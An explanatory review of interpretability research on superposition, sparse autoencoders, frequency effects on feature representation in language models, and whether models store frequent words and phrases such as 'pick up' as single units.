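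In the first regime, weak superposition, the network represents only the most frequent features, with little overlap between them, and the loss comes mainly from the features it drops. When α is above 1, the loss in the cleanest cases falls as 1 / m^(α−1), where m is the width, so halving the loss at α = 1.2 takes 32 times the width.

Under strong superposition, where every feature has a direction, doubling the width halves the loss. This is because when many more than m directions share m dimensions, the average squared overlap between them is about 1/m, and the squared error grows with the squared overlap. The relationship between width and loss hardly depends on how feature frequencies fall with rank, as long as they don't fall too steeply. At the same width, networks with stronger superposition also had a lower loss, which is the most direct evidence here in favour of sharing dimensions.

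For steeper distributions, Liu and colleagues found that the loss falls as 1/m^a, where a is roughly the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), so the exponent stays near 1 up to α = 1.5 and rises to about 2 at α = 2. They explain that only about m²/2 directions can all stay nearly perpendicular, so the rarer features beyond that number overlap heavily. When frequencies fall steeply, training reduces the errors on frequent features so much that the remaining loss comes mostly from these rarer features, whose total frequency shrinks quickly as m grows. Liu and colleagues fitted the rule to simulations and gave an argument for each extreme, but they don't claim to have derived the transition.

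Guo and colleagues used ordinary training and found that width alone can produce a similar change. Dropped features dominate the loss and extra width helps little until the model reaches a critical width, after which the loss falls as 1/m. Liu and colleagues found that frequent features tend to have longer directions, but Guo and colleagues found that they have shorter ones because they need less filtering. The rule that pushed lengths towards 1 in Liu and colleagues' experiments may explain the difference, but neither team tested this. Both found that frequent features overlap less with others, so overlap is a more reliable sign than length of how much space a feature has.

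Weight decay also had opposite effects, suppressing superposition in Liu and colleagues' networks but making related words cluster more strongly in Prieto and colleagues'. This is probably because the data differed. Independent features have nothing in common, so the most efficient way to shrink the weights is to drop some features. Words that occur together can share a few directions, which takes smaller weights than giving each word its own.

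### Do real models follow the same rule?

Liu and colleagues tested their predictions on four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, which range from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and defined its direction as the list of numbers a model stores to score that token. The average squared overlap between directions fell roughly as 1/width. They then modeled the loss as a constant plus a part that shrinks as a power of width, and estimated the exponent at 0.91 ± 0.04. At that rate, doubling the width removes 47% of the shrinking part, compared with 50% in the toy model.

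Token frequencies in the same comparison followed an exponent close to 1, for which the toy model predicts an average squared overlap of 1/width. The measured overlap agrees with that prediction, but this isn't strong evidence about how trained models arrange their features, because completely random directions have the same average squared overlap. The measurement therefore can't distinguish a learned arrangement from a random one.

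The loss measurement has a different weakness, because wider models in these families usually have more layers too, and layers affect the loss in ways a one-step autoencoder can't capture. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the part of the loss due to depth falls at a similar rate, which would leave the overall exponent near 1. If so, the exponent doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. Tokens are also only the simplest features a model might represent, so a count based on them leaves out grammar, topics and other features.

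### Counting features without knowing them

In the toy autoencoder, one can read the directions from W. A trained language model comes with no list of its features, so researchers have to estimate them. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, start with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite hidden states as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They add up how strongly each feature is active over many inputs and divide by the total to get its share, p_i. The number of effective features is then

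F = e^H, where H = − Σ p_i ln p_i

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one feature has 70% of the activity and three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of dimensions gives the measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means features must share dimensions. "Lossy compression" in the title refers to the errors caused by this sharing, not to a hidden state that keeps only what helps prediction.

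The measure worked well on 100 toy networks that represented 20 features in five dimensions. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' weights. But Bereska and colleagues take the formula from Shannon's theory, which limits the number of bits needed to send a message. Using it to count the dimensions needed to represent features is a modelling choice. F also gives more weight to features that are active more often, and because it is a single total, it can't show which features share dimensions with each other.

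A result from Bereska and colleagues fits the arithmetic of the two-feature example. They measured small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences and found about 12 effective features for reversing and 10 for sorting. When they reduced the number of dimensions below these values, the networks failed at the task instead of packing in more features than dimensions. The researchers suggest this is likely because such tasks use the same features on nearly every input. Features that are active most of the time would interfere with each other too often to share a dimension effectively.

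This measure gives a very different result for language. For an early layer of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, the paper reports 5,600 effective features in one passage and about 10,000 in another, or about 11 and 20 per dimension. Bereska and colleagues advise against taking the absolute numbers literally, since they vary with the size and training of the sparse autoencoder, and recommend using the measure only to compare networks analysed in the same way.

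### What toy models can't settle

The toy results suggest that almost any individual word, even a frequent one, would share dimensions with other features. Dedicated dimensions make sense for features that are active in a large fraction of inputs, or in networks wide enough to give every feature its own. Between these extremes, more frequent features seem to get more space and less interference, but not exclusive use of a dimension. How far this applies to language models is uncertain, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

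The question is hard partly because autoencoders and language models are trained on different tasks. An autoencoder has to reconstruct every feature of its input, so frequent features matter because they contribute to the loss often. A language model has to predict what comes next, so a rare feature, such as the name of a character who is about to speak, can matter more than a common one that doesn't help with prediction. The original toy model has separate settings for frequency and importance, but nobody knows how important each feature is in a trained language model.

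A language model must compute with its features as well as store them. Shi and colleagues describe proofs that, for certain families of logical tasks, a network needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them. The space a feature takes up in an autoencoder may therefore be a poor guide to the space it needs in a transformer.

Prieto and colleagues also trained a model closer to a real language model, a small transformer with a width of 768 and a vocabulary of 16,000 tokens. Its embeddings also contained groups of related words and a circle of months, so the clusters can arise in a network with attention, the mechanism that mixes in information from earlier tokens. But the transformer still had to retain information about its input, because they trained it to list which words had already appeared in the text rather than to predict the next word.

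## How are frequent features represented inside trained language models?

Toy networks tend to give frequent features more space and less interference. Researchers don't know a trained language model's features in advance, so they look for signs of a compact representation, such as a single direction, unit or linear map that captures a feature. Compression here still means superposition, although measurements of variance are also relevant to lossy compression of the input.

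### One linear map for a whole relation

A model that completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet" passes the musician's name through many layers of nonlinear calculation. For some kinds of fact, a simple formula gives nearly the same result:

o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the hidden state of the subject ("Miles Davis") at a middle layer, and o is the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). A single linear map, defined by the matrix W and the vector b, applies to every musician in the relation. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked whether models form such maps more often for facts that appear frequently in their training text.

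They estimated each map from eight examples. For each example, they calculated how much the numbers in o change when the numbers in s change slightly, and then averaged the results. To test a map, they used it to calculate, for example, the change to the hidden state of "Miles Davis" that should switch the model's prediction from "trumpet" to "guitar". They then made that change and checked whether the model predicted "guitar". The map's causality score is the share of these edits that succeed.

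The experiment covered 24 relations, such as countries and their largest cities or people and their mothers, in three open models. Merullo and colleagues could reconstruct the training batches for OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, so they counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same sequence (the stretch of text a model processes at once) up to eight points in training. For GPT-J, they counted co-occurrences in whole documents, which gives slightly higher figures. A passage can mention both France and Paris without stating that Paris is the capital, but earlier research had found that counting co-occurrences is a good substitute for counting statements of a fact.

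In the OLMo models, a relation's average number of co-occurrences had a correlation of 0.82 with its causality score, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. The average causality score exceeded 0.9 above about 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. Some relations had good maps below these thresholds.

The threshold depends on the number of co-occurrences rather than their rate. In OLMo-7B, about 1,000 co-occurrences were enough whether they came within the first 41 billion tokens or over 2 trillion, a rate about 50 times lower. In the toy autoencoders, by contrast, the space a feature gets depends on how often it occurs relative to other features. A fixed count suggests that the language models mainly needed enough examples to learn a relation, rather than enough room to represent it. OLMo-1B may have a higher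 threshold because it has less room, but three models are too few to tell.

The edits show that changing a model's hidden states changes its predictions in the way the map implies. They don't prove that frequency causes the maps to form, because Merullo and colleagues didn't change how often any fact occurred in training. Relations about countries, for example, may be both frequent and unusually regular, and the regularity could explain the maps.

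The thresholds also concern facts, not grammar. Grammatical features such as the plural or the past tense would occur more than 4,000 times within the first million tokens of English text, so a threshold of this size can't explain differences between common grammatical features.

The link between frequency and linear maps is regular enough that the quality of a map can help predict frequency. Merullo and colleagues trained a statistical model on OLMo-7B to estimate how often an object occurs in the training text from the quality of the map and the language model's confidence in its answer. When they applied it to GPT-J, 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% when they used only the language model's confidence and accuracy. When they trained on GPT-J and tested on OLMo, the advantage was smaller, at 49% against 41%.

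### How a sparse autoencoder works

To fit a linear map, researchers have to choose a relation first. A sparse autoencoder searches for features without being told what to look for. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, give the example of a model that has to predict the word "burglary" from a text about a muddy footprint and a broken window. Its hidden state x might combine two features:

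x ≈ h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + ...

The vectors v₁ and v₂ are the directions for "muddy footprint" and "broken window", and h₁ and h₂ are their strengths. Researchers can see only x. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions and strengths from a large collection of hidden states, in two steps that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write as follows (with x in place of their symbol for the hidden state):

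f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x′ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first step compares x with many learned directions and produces a list of numbers, f, most of which are zero. Each entry in f is a dictionary feature, and each column of W_dec is the direction for one feature. The second step multiplies each column by its feature's number in f and adds the results to get x′, a reconstruction of x. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′ while keeping few dictionary features active, either by penalising activity or by keeping only the largest entries of f.

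Unlike the toy autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder expands its input into a much longer list of numbers. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested dictionaries with 16,384 to 524,288 features on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with a width of 2,304.

A dictionary doesn't directly show which features a model uses. Chen and colleagues point out that more than one dictionary can fit the same hidden states, and that one common training method is sensitive to the random starting weights. Their own method adjusts each dictionary feature's bias during training to control how often it fires, so a feature's firing rate depends on the training method as well as the text.

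### Which concepts get a dictionary feature?

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. The more often a concept occurred in the data, the more likely it was to have its own dictionary feature, and larger dictionaries included rarer concepts. But the dictionaries did not cover everything the model had learned. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, while the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

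Autoencoders trained on image models can fail in the same way. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a search for purple underparts, a rare attribute in a collection of bird photographs. None of the four photographs returned showed it, which the paper attributes to the autoencoder having too few examples to learn a separate feature. This is a single case and doesn't involve language.

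Rare features aren't always represented worse than frequent ones. *C²R* (2026) examined features in Gemma-2-2B that detect words beginning with a particular letter. These features are prone to absorption, in which a general feature such as "starts with S" doesn't activate on a word because a more specific feature activates instead. Rare letters such as Q, J and X had absorption rates below 0.1, similar to or lower than those of the common letters C and S. Across all 26 letters, absorption rose slightly with frequency, if it changed at all. However, the feature dictionary was trained with a method designed to reduce absorption, and even a rare initial letter is common compared with the name of a London borough.

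### Why the method favours frequent features

The size of the dictionary is one cause. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that a language model has more features than any dictionary trained on it can hold. Training therefore pushes a sparse autoencoder, like the toy networks, to leave out rare features, whether or not the language model represents them.

Learning speed adds to the bias. Vafaii and colleagues show that the average update to an isolated feature's direction is proportional to the probability p that the feature is active. With plain gradient descent, the error in that direction shrinks in proportion to

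e^(−ηpt)

where η is the learning rate and t is the training time. If a feature that is on in 10% of inputs needs 1,000 updates to halve its error, a feature that is on in 0.1% needs 100,000. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, rescales the updates and narrows this gap. Under simplified conditions, though, Vafaii and colleagues prove that the ratio of learning times is still at least the square root of the ratio of frequencies. The rarer feature in this example would need at least ten times as long.

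Measuring the bias requires data whose true features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built such a benchmark by generating artificial hidden states from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features fire at rates from 40% down to 0.05%, but every feature's direction starts out random and has the same length, so frequent features in this benchmark have no simpler representation than rare ones.

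Vafaii and colleagues trained dictionaries with exactly as many features as the benchmark contains. They scored detection with F1, which is close to 1 only if a dictionary feature fires nearly every time the true feature is present and rarely otherwise.

| Method | F1, all features | F1, rarest quarter | Dictionary features that never fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.445 | 0.298 | 1,672 |
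| JumpReLU | 0.326 | 0.187 | 8,092 |
| Matryoshka | 0.546 | 0.405 | 5,159 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.783 | 0.824 | 2 |

The first three methods, which are common in research on language models, are much worse at detecting rare features than the average feature. Matching Pursuit does not have this weakness. It selects dictionary features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, which helps it separate overlapping directions. Its result shows that the hidden states contained enough information to detect the rare features, and that the other methods failed to recover it. The benchmark's features also vary in how strongly they fire, and many are arranged in hierarchies, so frequency may not explain the whole gap.

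Matching Pursuit's ranking depends on the size of the dictionary, so it isn't a general solution. With 4,096 dictionary features, its learned directions had an average similarity to the true ones of about 0.71, compared with 0.76 for Matryoshka's. With 16,384 features, the figures were 0.81 for Matching Pursuit and 0.58 for Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who used the smaller size, concluded that Matching Pursuit uses chance overlaps between directions to rebuild hidden states without learning the true features. Nobody knows how many features the dictionary should contain for a real language model.

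Vafaii and colleagues also designed a method called BeFOND, which compensates for rarity by making larger updates to features that are expected to fire less often. It detected rare features better than all the methods in the table. On Gemma-2-2B, at the largest dictionary size, individual BeFOND features identified concepts with an average accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 77.4% for Matryoshka. These scores don't separate frequent concepts from rare ones, so they don't show whether BeFOND finds more of the rare features in real language.

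Even for frequent features, a poor match from a sparse autoencoder is weak evidence that the model lacks a clear direction. The best sparse autoencoder that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, trained without labels, reached an F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The directions existed, but the autoencoders recovered them less reliably.

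### Compact grammatical features

To predict the verb in "The author of the books writes", a model has to retain the information that "author" is singular, even though the plural "books" comes right before the verb. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz et al., 2019) studied this kind of agreement in a recurrent network, an older design that processes one word at a time and updates a running memory. Two of the network's 1,300 units carried most of the long-distance information about number. Switching one off harmed agreement with singular subjects, and switching the other off harmed agreement with plural ones. Many more units carried number information over short distances, so the feature was compact only over long distances.

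Transformers can share grammatical features across languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (2025), Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B and found features for number, gender and tense that responded to many languages. When they removed only these features, the accuracy of classifiers trained to recognise the grammatical categories fell to near chance. They could also use the features to change the grammar of a model's translations.

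How frequent a feature is depends on whether it is counted in one language or across all the languages that share it. The plural may be rare in the training text for one language, but a plural feature shared by many languages is extremely common. A model can learn a direction for a shared feature from the most common languages in its training text and use it in the others.

These experiments are stronger evidence than a successful probe, because changing the units or features changed what could be read from the model or what it produced. But neither team varied how often a grammatical category occurred in training, so the experiments don't show that frequency made the features compact. Number and tense also follow fairly regular rules, and that regularity alone could encourage compact representations.

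### How much variance belongs to grammar?

Grammatical categories account for a small part of the variation in hidden states. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) compares language models with image classifiers, in which the representations of all images in a class can converge to nearly the same point late in training, an effect called neural collapse. If this happened in a language model, every context followed by "of" would have nearly the same hidden state, an extreme form of lossy compression of the input.

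Abrahao collected hidden states from the last layer but one of 14 models and grouped them by the token that came next. A clustering algorithm then sorted these tokens into ten categories, which partly matched parts of speech. The total variance splits exactly into three parts:

| Source of variance | Share in 13 models | Share in GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between contexts that precede the same token | 79–91% | 69% |
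| Differences between tokens in the same category | 4–13% | 4% |
| Differences between categories | 4–12% | 28% |

GPT-2 XL is an outlier because its category averages lie almost along a single line. In the models that Abrahao retested, the shares hardly changed when the number of tokens rose from about 500 to about 25,000. They also showed no consistent trend with model size between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

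Categories can matter even when they account for a small share of the variance, because ten category averages span at most nine dimensions. In GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, categories account for 4.3% of the variance, so each of those nine dimensions carries on average nearly four times as much category variance as an average dimension carries in total. The clustering algorithm may account for much of this concentration, since it favours directions with high variance. When Abrahao applied the same procedure to random points with matching variances, the separation between groups in the real models was only 1.1 to 1.75 times as large as in the random points.

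The average hidden states of tokens within a category tend to lie further apart when the context gives more information about which of those tokens comes next. Frequency doesn't explain this spread either. Abrahao found a correlation of 0.755 between the information and the spread, after controlling for the category's total frequency, the number of tokens in it and how evenly they are used. The spread is especially large in categories such as determiners, where the context nearly settles which token comes next.

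For a category with only two tokens, Abrahao proved a lower limit on the spread of all its hidden states:

D ≥ 16q(1 − q)I / R²

D is the variance of the hidden states, q is the average probability of the first token, and I is the information, in natural-log units, that the context gives about the choice. R is an upper limit on the distance between the vectors the model uses to score the two tokens. If the context never affected the choice, I would be zero and the formula would allow all the hidden states to be identical. The underlying inequality held for all 286 pairs that Abrahao tested, but the typical variance was 21 times the minimum, so the proof explains why some variation must remain but not how much.

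In one case, the number of different tokens in a category matters more than how often they occur. Weight decay penalises each token's scoring vector separately, so if 1,000 tokens share a component, it penalises that component 1,000 times, even if most of the tokens are rare. As expected, categories with more tokens had shorter average scoring vectors in all 24 comparisons across models and groupings. After Abrahao controlled for the number of tokens, total frequency had no consistent effect. Weight decay has not been confirmed as the cause, because no experiment removed it from training.

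The share of variance between categories also changes during training. In most of the Pythia models, it rose to 15–21% within the first thousand steps, then fell to roughly 5–7%. In four of the six model sizes, it later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. A measurement at a single point in training can therefore mislead about how much space grammar takes up in a model.

### A direction for frequency itself

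Models also represent how frequent a word is. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, tested ten models with 304 million to 32 billion parameters. In their main comparison, they averaged each word's hidden states over 50 sentences, then trained linear probes to predict 58 properties of words, including ten measures of frequency. A linear probe gives each dimension of the hidden state a weight, and together the weights define a direction. Words further along a frequency probe's direction should be more common.

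Probes read frequency most accurately from early layers, and emotional tone and concreteness from later ones. Tikhomirova and Wulff compared each probe with one trained on shuffled values, so the probes are unlikely to have succeeded just because they had many weights to adjust.

These results don't show that the models use a frequency direction, because Tikhomirova and Wulff didn't change the hidden states along it. The researchers also averaged the hidden states of words with several tokens, which are more often rare, so the probe may partly distinguish these averages from single tokens. The frequencies came from collections of speech and writing, not from each model's training text.

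Abrahao found that in all 14 models, the average hidden state before a frequent token tended to be closer to the overall mean than the average before a rare one. The rank correlations between frequency and distance from the mean ranged from −0.25 to −0.38. Sampling may account for a small part of this, because an average over fewer examples is noisier and so tends to be further from the overall mean. With 50 examples, the minimum in the study, noise would add roughly a tenth of the typical squared distance.

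A token's average hidden state could lie near the centre while its individual hidden states vary along many dimensions, so a token close to the mean isn't necessarily represented compactly. Token frequency also affects measurements of whole categories. More frequent categories lay closer to the centre, but about 70% of this effect remained when Abrahao shuffled tokens of similar frequency between categories, so most of it came from the frequencies of individual tokens.

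### More compact, or only easier to find?

Merullo and colleagues ask whether frequent concepts are more often represented linearly or are only easier to identify with current methods. For sparse autoencoders, ease of discovery could explain much of the pattern. In the benchmark, they were biased towards frequent features even though those features' directions were no simpler. A count of dictionary features therefore can't show how a language model divides its space between frequent and rare concepts. Linear probes can have a similar bias, since they recover a frequent feature more accurately than a rare one even when the two share a dimension equally.

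The linear maps for facts are harder to dismiss because Merullo and colleagues fitted every map with eight examples, however common the relation was, so frequent relations didn't give the method more data. OLMo-7B also learned one rare relation, between stars and their constellations, without forming a single linear map that worked for most of the facts. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average in its training text. With a few examples in the prompt, the model still named the right constellation 84% of the time, but the linear map had a causality score of only 44%.

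Even in this case, the model might use several linear maps for different groups of stars, or a nonlinear calculation that is compact in some other way. Only one other relation, between products and companies, showed a similarly large gap. Accuracy and causality were otherwise close in the final model, so when a rare relation had a poor map, the model's accuracy on it was often low too.

A controlled experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers would train otherwise identical models on texts in which a chosen feature occurs at different rates, then search each model for that feature using the same method and number of examples. If the models used the feature equally well, but recovering it from the model trained on fewer occurrences took more directions or a nonlinear readout, the difference in frequency would be the likely cause.

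## Are frequent phrases stored as single units?

In this section, compression means holistic storage, in which a model represents a phrase such as "in spite of" as a single unit. Linguists have long disagreed about which phrases people store this way, and some researchers now look for holistic storage in language models.

### What people store

Researchers agree that people store idioms such as "break a leg", whose meaning doesn't follow from their parts, but disagree about regular phrases. Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026) describe two positions in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models*. Steven Pinker and Michael Ullman argued in 2002 that people store only irregular forms such as "went" and compute everything that a rule can produce, such as "walked". Joan Bybee and later Adele Goldberg argued that people also store regular words and phrases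 they use often. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add in *Everyone Was Right* that, on this second view, people may have to store a phrase as a unit before it can develop quirks of its own.

Several findings support Bybee and Goldberg. Speakers make fewer inflection errors on frequent words, even regular ones. They also shorten "don't" more in "I don't know" than in less common phrases such as "I don't go", which is hard to explain if "don't" has the same representation in both.

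In a 2009 experiment, Vsevolod Kapatsinski and Joshua Radicke asked people to respond as soon as they heard "up", either inside a word or in a phrase such as "pick up". People responded faster in phrases of medium frequency than in rare ones, probably because a familiar verb led them to expect "up". Their responses slowed again in the most frequent phrases, where that expectation should have made them fastest. One explanation is that listeners recognise a very common phrase as a whole, which makes its parts harder to notice.

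### What the tokeniser merges before training

Before the model processes any text, the tokeniser partly determines which words are stored as single units. Suppose a sample contains "up" ten times, "cup" five times and "cut" three times. The adjacent pair "u" and "p" occurs 15 times, more than any other, so byte-pair encoding joins it first. The most common pair is then "c" and "up", with five occurrences, so "cup" becomes the next token. If the vocabulary is then full, "cut" remains three separate tokens.

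A word with its own token gets its own list of numbers at the model's input, even if the word is regular. Rarer words are split into pieces that often have nothing to do with meaning. Llama 2's tokeniser splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", as Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. Nobody could work out the word's meaning from the meanings of those pieces, so a model that handles it correctly must have learned something about the combination.

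Tokenisers usually don't join pieces across a space, so "pick up" reaches the model as at least two tokens. If the model stores the phrase as a unit, it has to learn to do so during training.

### Rebuilding words from pieces

Researchers use the term "detokenisation" for combining tokens into larger units. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 paper, which suggested that a model's first layers turn words split into several tokens into a representation of their meaning. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in detail in *From Tokens to Words*, mainly on Llama 2 7B.

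Kaplan and colleagues first tested whether the model distinguishes words from nonsense. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier then labelled each item by comparing the hidden state of its last token with those of known examples. The classifier performed near chance in the first layers and reached 89% accuracy at layer 13. When it used the second-to-last token instead, accuracy reached only 61%. They conclude that the model recognises complete words rather than familiar sequences of tokens. But the comparison doesn't fully separate these two explanations, because the last token also follows a longer sequence, which gives the model more evidence of whether the sequence is familiar.

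Next, they split words that are normally a single token into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they looked for the token whose input representation was closest to the hidden state of the last piece. For 93.2% of the words, the closest token was the original whole word in at least one layer. When words contained typing errors, the model recovered the correctly spelled word less often, in 66% of cases.

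Words that the tokeniser always splits have no whole-word token for comparison. For these, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the hidden state of the word's last piece into a prompt asking the model to repeat a word. For example, given only the hidden state of "appiness" from "un-h-appiness", the model could write "unhappiness" in full. The model reproduced 64% of words from hidden states in layers 5 to 7, and 77.4% from at least one layer. They suggest that the model may have no whole-word representation for the other 22.6%.

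The last piece of a word drew heavily on the earlier pieces through attention in layers 1 and 2, and much less in later layers. Feedforward steps, which process each token separately, then added something close to the whole word's representation. The strongest evidence comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted the feedforward updates that matched the whole word, about 5% of the total. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random updates had almost no effect.

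These deletions also changed the model's answers. When the researchers split the names of countries and asked the model for their capitals, accuracy fell from 88% to 41%, whereas random deletions lowered it to 74%.

The deletion experiment shows that a model can retrieve a regular word, such as "eating", when the tokeniser has stored it as a single token. Every word in the experiment had its own token, so the model had processed each one as a unit throughout training. The result doesn't show whether the model would store "eating" without that help, so it supports Bybee and Goldberg less than the word's regularity suggests.

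The whole-word representations are also useful in practice. Kaplan and colleagues converted them into new tokens for Llama 2 7B and trained only a small adjustment to the new entries. Texts then needed 10.5% to 14.5% fewer tokens, and next-token accuracy on Wikipedia text fell only slightly, from 52.2% to 51.9%.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the process more precisely by copying internal values from one run of a model into another run and seeing which ones mattered. In Llama 2 7B, they traced the process to two stages within layer 1. Across twelve models, it took 1 to 5 layers in those that encode word order by rotating vectors and 5 to 10 in those that learn a separate vector for each position. Kaplan and colleagues could usually read out the whole word only several layers later, so the combination may happen before their methods can detect it.

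Neither experiment varied how often a word occurred in training. Kaplan and colleagues report that the real words their classifier labelled as nonsense were often rare, such as "Unitarianism", but they give only a few examples.

### Do the pieces disappear?

If a model replaces the pieces of a word with a single unit, the pieces should become harder to find. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify, from a token's hidden state, that token and the ones just before it. For most tokens, this information remained readable through the early layers. But at the last token of a multi-token word or a name such as "Star Wars", it quickly faded, an effect they call erasure. The hidden state at "Wars" no longer clearly showed either "Star" or "Wars".

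The information may not be lost, even though this looks like lossy compression of the input. Kaplan and colleagues recovered most multi-token words, with all their tokens in order, from layers 5 to 7 of the same model. The model may identify the word and then retrieve its tokens from memory, or the hidden state may still contain the tokens in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Feucht and colleagues turned erasure into a score for finding stored units in ordinary text. For a sequence of n tokens, it is

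score = [δ(last, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

A probe on token t predicts the token i places earlier, and δ(t, i) is the drop between layers 1 and 9 in the probability it gives the correct token. The sum covers i = 1 and i = 2. A drop raises a sequence's score if the earlier token is in the sequence and lowers it otherwise. In "Cal-g-ary", for example, the fragment "g-ary" scores lower because the probability of "Cal", which is outside the fragment, also drops.

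In 500 Wikipedia articles, the method found about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 and 900 for Llama 3. Multi-token words or names made up 44.9% of the Llama 2 sequences but only 5% of the Llama 3 sequences. Llama 3's list of tokens is four times as long, so fewer ordinary words have to be reassembled from several tokens. The Llama 3 sequences included longer expressions such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding".

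The second of these would be a good candidate for a stored phrase, but the method is too unreliable to settle the question. It missed more than 98% of the multi-token words in the articles, and its other finds can't be checked because there is no list of a model's true units. Feucht and colleagues also did not establish whether the score rises with frequency in the training text.

### A probe for "up"

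The experiment on verb phrases with "up" directly tests the effect of frequency. Houghton and colleagues trained a probe on 1,000 uses of "up" as a preposition outside such phrases and 1,000 other words from the same sentences. They applied the probe to "up" in phrases such as "pick up". They reasoned that if a model composes every phrase from its parts, "up" should resemble the ordinary preposition about equally in all of them. If the model stores frequent phrases as units, the resemblance should weaken as phrase frequency rises.

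Houghton and colleagues tested OLMo-3 7B on 4,081 phrases and three smaller models, with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on 1,039. They trained the smaller models on BabyLM, a collection of about 150 million tokens. They call this comparable to a human's experience, since an average student has encountered around 350 million words. But training made 20 passes through the collection, so the median phrase, which occurs 34 times in it, appeared about 680 times.

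For each phrase, the researchers measured frequency and predictability separately. Frequency is the number of times the phrase occurs. Predictability compares how often the verb occurs with and without "up":

log-predictability = log [count(verb + up) / (count(verb) − count(verb + up))]

"Go up" is frequent but not very predictable, because many other words can follow "go". The correlation between frequency and predictability was only 0.25 to 0.34, so a regression could estimate the effect of each while holding the other constant.

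A falling score could simply mean that "up" has a different sense in common phrases such as "give up", where it has little to do with height. To control for this, Houghton and colleagues trained a second probe that also had to recognise "up" inside words such as "cup" and "puppy", where it has no meaning of its own. They also ran versions of both tests on Whisper-small, a speech-recognition model whose encoder processes the sound and whose decoder writes the text.

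The table shows how much the probe's score at the final layer changed when frequency or predictability rose by one standard deviation. The score is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that the probe gives to "up". A dagger marks estimates whose 95% interval includes zero.

| Model | Frequency, preposition probe | Predictability, preposition probe | Frequency, broader probe | Predictability, broader probe |
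|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | −1.00 | −2.72 | −0.84 | −2.00 |
| BabyLM 125M | −0.42 | −0.20 | −0.76 | −0.09† |
| BabyLM 350M | −0.71 | −0.23 | −0.71 | −0.87 |
| BabyLM 1.3B | −0.74 | −0.14 | −0.84 | +0.14 |
| Whisper decoder | −0.18 | −0.70 | +0.05† | −0.78 |
| Whisper encoder | +0.06† | −0.07† | +0.19 | −0.14 |

All four text models show the effect of frequency with both probes, so the effect doesn't depend on a probe that looks only for the preposition.

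The effect on the probe's probability is also small. For a phrase of average frequency and predictability, the probe on OLMo-3 gives "up" a probability of about 99.97%. Raising both measures by one standard deviation lowers this only to about 98.9%. "Up" therefore remains easy to identify even in common phrases, which fits better with the gradual change that Houghton and colleagues describe than with a single unit replacing the parts.

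Their claims about predictability are less well supported. They say its effect grows with scale, but it doesn't grow steadily under either probe among the BabyLM models, which differ in size but share the same training text. Under the broader probe, the effect is absent in the smallest model, negative in the middle one and positive in the largest. OLMo-3 shows a strong negative effect, but it has both more parameters and far more training data, so the comparison can't show which is responsible.

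The method description sets a minimum of 20 occurrences per phrase, but the item statistics include phrases with as few as 2 occurrences for OLMo-3 and 10 for the smaller models. Rare phrases have noisy counts, though this seems unlikely to create an effect that appears in all four models.

### Does the effect extend to speech?

The Whisper results give less support to storage than the paper's summary suggests. Speakers shorten common phrases, so the researchers controlled for the duration of "up". With the preposition probe, the decoder's score fell as both frequency and predictability increased. But the decoder produces text and had the correct transcript as input, so it works much like the other language models. The encoder, which receives only sound, showed no clear effect of either measure at its final layer.

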